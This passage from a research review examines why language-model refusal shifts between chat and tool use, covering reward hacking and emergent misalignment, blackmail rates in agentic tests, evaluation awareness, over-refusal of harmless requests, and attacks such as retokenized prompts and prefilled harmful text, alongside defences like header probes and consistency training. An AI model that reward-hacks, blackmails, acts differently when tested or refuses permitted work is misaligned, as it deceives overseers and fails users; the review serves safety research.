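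An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap in a model that had learned to get high scores by cheating, known as reward hacking. After chat-style safety training, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. One remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it can cheat without taking on a malicious role.

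In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how well such remedies work. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary helpful chats and code with undisclosed security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone makes these models misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. The table shows how often models trained on a mix that was 90% flawed code gave misaligned answers to the same set of general questions.

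| Model | No system prompt | Told to answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The chats taught the models to behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved when the format resembled code. Training on 10,000 ordinary chats after the flawed code didn't remove the misbehaviour either. In models trained with inoculation prompting, system prompts similar in form to the one used in training could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite.

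These results support coverage as a general principle, but they concern misbehaviour broadly. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested refusal more directly. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers, none of which involved tools. They then asked each model to use a particular web page for a harmful purpose and recorded whether it fetched the page.

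Refusal learned in text can evidently carry over to tools. After this training, the rate of harmful tool calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, while these models still made 95 to 99% of the harmless calls. If refusal were learned only for the training format, the training should have had little effect on tool calls. The results for the other four models are unclear because one made fewer harmless calls, two stopped making them, and one got stuck repeating tool-call tokens. The size of the transfer is also uncertain because each model had only one training run.

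Kutasov and colleagues found an even clearer case of transfer in Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests, which lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. They then got the same result from a data set about one twenty-eighth the size, which contained only chats where the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

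Examples can therefore have a large effect even when their format is different, and little effect when it is right. The quality of the advice mattered greatly, since skipping a final rewrite of the answers left the rate at 19%.

Safety training in the missing format can still work. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training agents for safety made them much safer, and that 84% of the gain remained after a later round of training for helpfulness.

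*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents are least safe at the start of a session. Across seven models, safety improved by 9 to 52% when agents first completed some ordinary tool tasks. Those tasks made the context less like chat, so if refusal depended only on how well safety training covered the format, safety should have fallen.

Models may also lack a way to refuse in the new format. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused AgentHarm's harmful tasks as plain tool-calling agents. Without further training, they refused much more often once they had a refusal tool and a prompt structure with a safety check. They also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks, up from zero. GPT-5's initial refusal rate of zero on harmful tasks is hard to reconcile with the high rate that Hadeliya and colleagues measured on tasks from the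 same benchmark, so it probably depends on the setup. The improvement still suggests that missing training wasn't the only obstacle. A refusal tool gives the model a permitted way to start its response with a refusal, which fits the shallow account, but the safety check may explain much of the improvement.

### Accidental patterns in the data

A broader version of the coverage explanation is that a model can learn to associate a behaviour with surface features of its training examples instead of with the intended principle. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each with its own typical wording and layout. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, warning that the request was probably illegal.

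Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find unwarranted refusals. All 75 of the final results for GPT-5.1 and for Sonnet 4.5 were such refusals, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search kept only the prompts that worked best, so these figures don't estimate how often users would encounter the problem. But the failures usually persisted after rewording. They traced many of the failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to patterns in its supervised fine-tuning data.

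An accidental association between format and refusal in the training data can explain why a change of format sometimes increases refusal. Adding a blank image made about as many models stricter as looser. If models only lacked safety examples with images, the blank image should have weakened refusal. An accidental association between images and refusal could strengthen or weaken it, depending on the data. Nobody has traced the blank-image effect to particular training examples, though.

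### Openings a base model already knows

If pretraining links openings to kinds of text, changing only the opening of an answer should change whether a base model refuses. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), using the base version of Olmo 3 7B and XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests. They fixed the first one to three tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest.

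"I'm sorry" led the model to refuse both unsafe requests and safe ones, such as a question about stopping a Python process. A new paragraph beginning with "Okay" made it refuse more selectively, much like the post-trained versions of Olmo, and only 0.2% of its answers to unsafe requests were harmful. With different punctuation and spacing around "Okay", 42.4% were harmful.

To see where these behaviours might come from, the researchers compared hidden states from the answers with hidden states from training documents. For each answer state, they found the ten most similar document states and noted the kinds of document they came from. "I'm sorry" shifted the matches towards refusal text, "How" towards code and science, and both forms of "Okay" towards worked-out reasoning. The two forms of "Okay" had very different safety results, so this similarity can't by itself explain why the model refused.

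The causal evidence comes from mathematics. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of the base model's training, then retrained the model from the same checkpoint. When answers had to start with "Chicken", accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 2.4% with the original data to 37.2%. In another version, they also placed "Okay" before questions in the training data. Answers that started with "Okay" then mostly posed a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. Training data can therefore create or change a word's effect on the rest of the answer. The same is probably true for refusal, but it isn't established because the researchers didn't test refusal by editing the training data.

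Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for maths also changed their models most at the first two tokens, mainly by making a useful opening more likely. The concentration of changes in the first few tokens that Qi and colleagues found evidently occurs outside safety training too.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found little sign that post-training merely strengthens a refusal direction already present in the Olmo 3 7B base model. The refusal directions before and after post-training had a cosine similarity of 0.155, above the 0.07 expected from a matched random comparison but far below the 0.76 for the model's representation of moral content. Labunets likewise found that ablating a refusal direction had almost no effect in the OLMo 2 base model, which rarely refused anyway, but had a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning.

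These findings are consistent with the experiments with fixed openings. Fixing an opening tests how a model continues once it has begun to refuse, while the refusal direction affects whether it begins. A model could learn how to continue a refusal during pretraining and when to start one during post-training. "Pretraining" is a loose term here, because the Olmo base model's data already included refusals and synthetic reasoning.

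Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training has gaps, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it about how an AI would behave. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories contained no demonstrations of refusing with tools, so a better refusal opening or training data closer to the test would not explain the drop well.

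### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Narrow training coverage is the best-supported explanation for the gap between chat and tools, but only if "coverage" includes the variety and reasoning of the examples as well as their format. As further evidence, Rodríguez and colleagues found that their models' hidden states shifted as soon as tools were visible, before any explicit instruction to call them. Competition for the first token may explain much of the remaining dependence on format, particularly in multiple choice.

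No published study seems to track refusal both in chat and with tools across training stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on chat prompts. On one set of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% in the finished chat model. On another set, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8%. Preference optimisation made the model less safe on both sets. Testing each stage with tools as well could show whether preference optimisation also creates the gap in refusal between chat and tool use.

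Such a test should give every checkpoint the same harmful and harmless requests in both formats. Base models seldom write valid tool calls, so researchers could compare how likely an answer is to start with a refusal and how likely it is to start with a call. They should also begin the model's answer with a refusal in both formats and let the model continue. If it then refuses equally well in both, the formats differ mainly in whether the model starts to refuse.

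The second part would train several copies of one base model on the same harmful requests. The requests would always appear as chat for some copies, and would appear with tools half the time for others. Within each group, some copies would be trained on refusals that all start with the same word, and others on refusals that start with many different words. All copies would also need the same training on harmless tool use so that they could make tool calls.

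If narrow coverage causes the gap, training on the examples with tools should close it whether or not the openings vary. If shallow training causes it, varied openings should narrow it even when every example is a chat. To test whether the gap is inherited from pretraining, researchers would edit the base model's training data so that text laid out like tool calls contained refusals more often, then repeat the same post-training. A smaller gap would show that pretraining contributes.

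Each condition would need several training runs, since the results of a single run can depend on chance. Testing harmless requests would be just as important, because a model that stopped using tools altogether would seem to have closed the gap.

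## Should developers use these shifts or guard against them?

If context can make a model refuse more, developers can increase refusals by rewording a system prompt. This takes minutes, while safety training takes data, computing time and a new round of tests. But anyone else who can add text to the context may also be able to shift refusal, including users and people who write web pages that an agent reads. That gives developers a reason to train the shifts away. The better choice depends on how well a control distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and on whether it still works when the context changes again.

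### Making a model reconsider

Chat models refuse most reliably at the start of an answer. To measure how quickly refusal weakens after that, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) started models' answers with harmful text and let the models continue. After 500 tokens of such text, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in each of four test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of requests after only 100 tokens.

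Their remedy is to reinsert the assistant header, the template tokens that normally separate a request from its answer. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens as if starting a new reply. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues. This "rethinking" version needs no training. Instead of generating extra text, a second version applies a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the hidden state at the reinserted header.

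The method uses the template's role in refusal. Probes at the header tokens distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family tested, consistently better than probes on the answer's last token. Leong and colleagues had also monitored answers with a harm direction taken from the template tokens, but they applied it to the answer's own tokens.

For Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens, rethinking raised refusal to between 79% and 94%, and the probe raised it to at least 99.7%. The probe also cut the average success rate of four published attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. On XSTest's safe questions, the probe raised false alarms for 0.4%, compared with 6.2% for rethinking. Gemma already refuses 14.0% of those questions, and neither version can lower that rate because both can only stop answers.

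A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly as long as writing one token. Checking after every 25 tokens, as in the tests against attacks, therefore adds about 4% to response time. At the same interval, rethinking could make the model write up to 80% more text. False alarms also add up over a long answer. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks would stop 2% of harmless answers, and 200 would stop 18%. Checks on the same answer are not independent in practice, so the true rates would probably be lower, but developers should measure them on answers of the length their product gives.

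Rethinking works only as well as the model's own refusals. It did worse on a distilled DeepSeek model, although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful text. But unlike the probe, rethinking doesn't need access to hidden states. In Claude Sonnet 4, it restored the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could run the same check just before each action. The probe would probably need new training data, because harm directions partly rotate between chat and tool use.

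### Steering only when a condition holds

Adding a refusal direction to every hidden state makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore add it only when the input matches a condition. They compute one vector, *v*, that causes refusal and another, *c*, that represents a kind of request, such as harmful ones. In simplified form, the method is

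$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } s(h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad s(h) = \frac{|h\cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

Here *s* measures how closely the state lines up with *c*, and θ is a threshold. Suppose *c* is (1, 0) and θ is 0.5. The state (3, 4) has a score of 3/5 = 0.6, so the software steers the model towards refusal. The state (1, 4) has a score of 0.24, so the software does not steer. In practice, the software checks the score at one layer and usually steers at others.

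The table shows refusal rates before and after conditional steering for 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The last two columns are calculated from these rates, with the usual correction where a rate is zero.

| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | *d'* | *c* (criterion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 3.0 → 3.3 | 1.6 → 0.3 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 | 1.7 → 2.6 | 0.8 → 0.2 |
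| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 | 1.5 → 2.9 | 1.6 → 0.5 |

Sensitivity rose in all three models, most in Hermes, so the method did not just make them more likely to refuse. In Qwen, though, most of the change was in the criterion.

The harmless requests made this an easy test, though. They were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and came from the same collection as the harmless examples used to build the condition vector. A condition that separates those from harmful requests may still misfire on a question about stopping a Python process, and the rates in the table don't measure how often that would happen.

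Developers can also combine conditions, or reverse them so that, for example, a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversed conditions worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others. For example, a model allowed to respond only to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one allowed to respond only to requests for legal opinions.

Lee and colleagues used an automatic search to set the condition's layer, threshold and direction of comparison. In Hermes, the best rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048, the opposite of the rule in the formula. A developer can't expect settings copied from one model to work in another.

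### Why relying on such controls is risky

Most of these controls also affect harmless requests. A long safety prompt nearly doubled over-refusal in one test, and steering strong enough to stop unsafe tool calls made two models almost stop using tools.

The same context can also have opposite effects in closely related models. A blank image made one version of Qwen3-VL-8B stricter and another version looser. A correction that pushes the hidden state back by a fixed amount could therefore weaken refusal after a routine model update.

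A control may also be lost when the model is used in a different product. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the models responded less well than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that parts of their behaviour on child safety could be better. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app, and said it was also working on them in training. Updating the prompt was a sensible quick fix, but a company that builds its own product on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it may not have the same protection.

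### Training a model to ignore differences in form

The alternative is to train a model to behave the same way when a change of form carries no information. Tokenization allows a cleaner test of this than most changes of form, because the text itself stays the same. A tokenizer might normally split "teapot" into "tea" and "pot", but the pieces "t", "eap" and "ot" spell the same word. Training text nearly always uses the normal split.

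Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested how unusual ways of splitting a request into tokens affect refusal in OLMo 2 7B. With normal tokens, none of 200 harmful requests drew an unsafe answer. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens led to unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts. The rate was 40.0% when the researchers searched for the most damaging split for each request.

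The unusual splits weakened the refusal signal more than the model's representation of the topic. A classifier trained to separate harmful from benign requests at the decision position recognised every normally tokenized harmful request, but only 60.3% of them with random splits and 31.7% with the most damaging splits found by the search. The accuracy of a second classifier, which identified the request's topic, fell from 76.2% to about 57 to 59% with either kind of split.

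An intervention supports drift as the cause. The researchers took 80 of the split requests that had drawn unsafe answers and added a refusal direction to the model's hidden state. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and only 5.0% still drew unsafe answers. When the researchers added a random direction of the same size instead, 92.5% still drew unsafe answers. The part of the model that turns the signal into a refusal still worked, but the unusual tokens had not activated it.

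To repair this, Wolf and colleagues used consistency training. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and trained a second copy, the student. The reference receives a request in its normal tokens $t$ and writes an answer *y*. The student receives the same request in unusual tokens $t'$ and learns to predict that answer with the same probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid t, y_{<j}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid t', y_{<j})\bigr)$$

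The loss is zero when the split makes no difference. Training needs no example answers or safety labels, because the target is the model's own behaviour on normal tokens. In another version, the student matches the reference's hidden states at the end of the prompt instead of its output probabilities. The table shows the results for both versions and three comparisons.

| Training | Unsafe answers under attack (%) | Safe XSTest questions refused (%) |
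|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Own answers, normal tokens only | 32.5 | 10.2 |
| Fixed example answers, unusual tokens | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| Consistency of output probabilities | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Consistency of hidden states | 3.8 | 6.4 |

Three of the methods nearly eliminated the attack's success, but training on fixed example answers more than tripled over-refusal. Consistency training left over-refusal almost unchanged in this model. However, every trained version of Llama 3.2 3B refused more safe questions than the original. Consistency training also lowered accuracy on some ordinary benchmarks.

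The training had to include harmful requests, because with only benign ones the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time. Benign-only training removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer hidden states for normally and unusually split harmful requests, but the refusal signal remained just as fragile. A developer who checks only the similarity of hidden states could therefore wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

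The repair doesn't always extend to other changes of form. Both consistency versions also resisted random spelling errors, which had raised unsafe answers in the original model from zero to 19.5%. But matching output probabilities made OLMo and Gemma 3 4B more vulnerable to one attack that adds text to the request, while matching hidden states made them less vulnerable.

Developers can also train models on larger changes to prompt structure. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) trained three vision-language models on harmful and harmless requests with swapped role labels and moved images. Average attack success on one test set fell from 21–75%, depending on the model, to below 3%, and the models refused fewer than 11% of ordinary instructions.

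Complete invariance would be the wrong goal, however, because some differences should affect the model's answer. A tool that can send money changes what a request could lead to, and an instruction to answer with one letter limits what the answer discloses. Splitting the same text differently doesn't change the information in it, so it shouldn't change the answer. A developer has to decide which differences should matter before training the model to ignore the rest.

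### Testing refusal where people use the model

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, with most major releases. Recent cards cover several contexts, and a model can get worse in one without getting worse in the others. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5, and it refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as recent models. The safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its handling of both single requests and longer conversations.

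The next version's card also has separate chapters on harmlessness and agentic safety, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Separate results can reveal weaknesses in each context, but they measure the effect of context only if the requests are the same in each.

Tests should also use the same settings as the product. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users because these account for the vast majority of use. The product's safeguards matter too, since a test of the model alone would miss their effect. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone.

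Tests need to pair harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects, in every context. According to the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model on difficult conversations based on real use and mainly measured how often it avoided disallowed output. That is a reasonable test of harm, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. With refusal rates for both kinds of request, a developer can calculate *d'* and *c* and see whether a model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more often.

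Small tests can't detect moderate shifts. With 100 requests in each context and refusal rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between two independent samples is about 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 requests, it shrinks to about 4 points. Using the same requests in both contexts usually narrows it further.

Developers of models that accept images can easily add a test that repeats the text requests with a blank image. Because the image is blank, its content can't explain any change in refusal. In the tests described earlier, blank images and everyday photographs had nearly the same effect, and Shayegani and colleagues got almost identical results with a picture of firearms and one of flowers. A blank image doesn't replace tests with harmful pictures, but it shows how much of those pictures' effect comes from having an image at all.

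Testers should score each of an agent's tool calls as well as its final message. They should record what the agent did before it refused and whether anyone could undo those actions. On harmless tasks, they should also score whether the agent completed the task.

Being tested is also a context that could affect how often a model refuses. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If models refuse more when they detect a test, even a well-matched test will overstate how often they refuse in ordinary use. Including requests that closely resemble real traffic should reduce this problem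 but can't rule it out.

### With and without access to the weights

A developer who uses someone else's model through an API can choose the system prompt, the answer format and the tools. The developer should choose the system prompt that best balances two kinds of error on their own requests, refusing harmless ones and complying with harmful ones. If the format allows only certain answers, one of them should be a refusal, because several capable models refused much more often when they had that option.

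For tool use, the firmest control is software outside the model, which can block a forbidden call whether or not the model detects the harm. A developer could also have the model assess each request in plain chat before giving it any tools, because models refuse harmful requests more often there. This would cause some false refusals, since the models tested on AgentHarm also refused many of its harmless requests in chat. Developers can also get the model to rethink partway through an answer if the API lets them insert the assistant header there.

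With access to the weights, a developer can also use the header probe, conditional steering or activation capping. The developer must recalibrate each of these for every model and format, and include harmless requests that sound risky in the test cases. The developer can also add tools and images to the safety training data and use consistency training to make the model ignore differences that carry no information. A company that runs its own model is probably safest doing that training first and keeping a header probe as a second check, since the probe still caught most harmful text after further training had weakened the model's own refusals.

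Developers who release their weights have fewer options, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off a probe or leave out a system prompt. Only the changes made in training come with the model, and further training can weaken those too.
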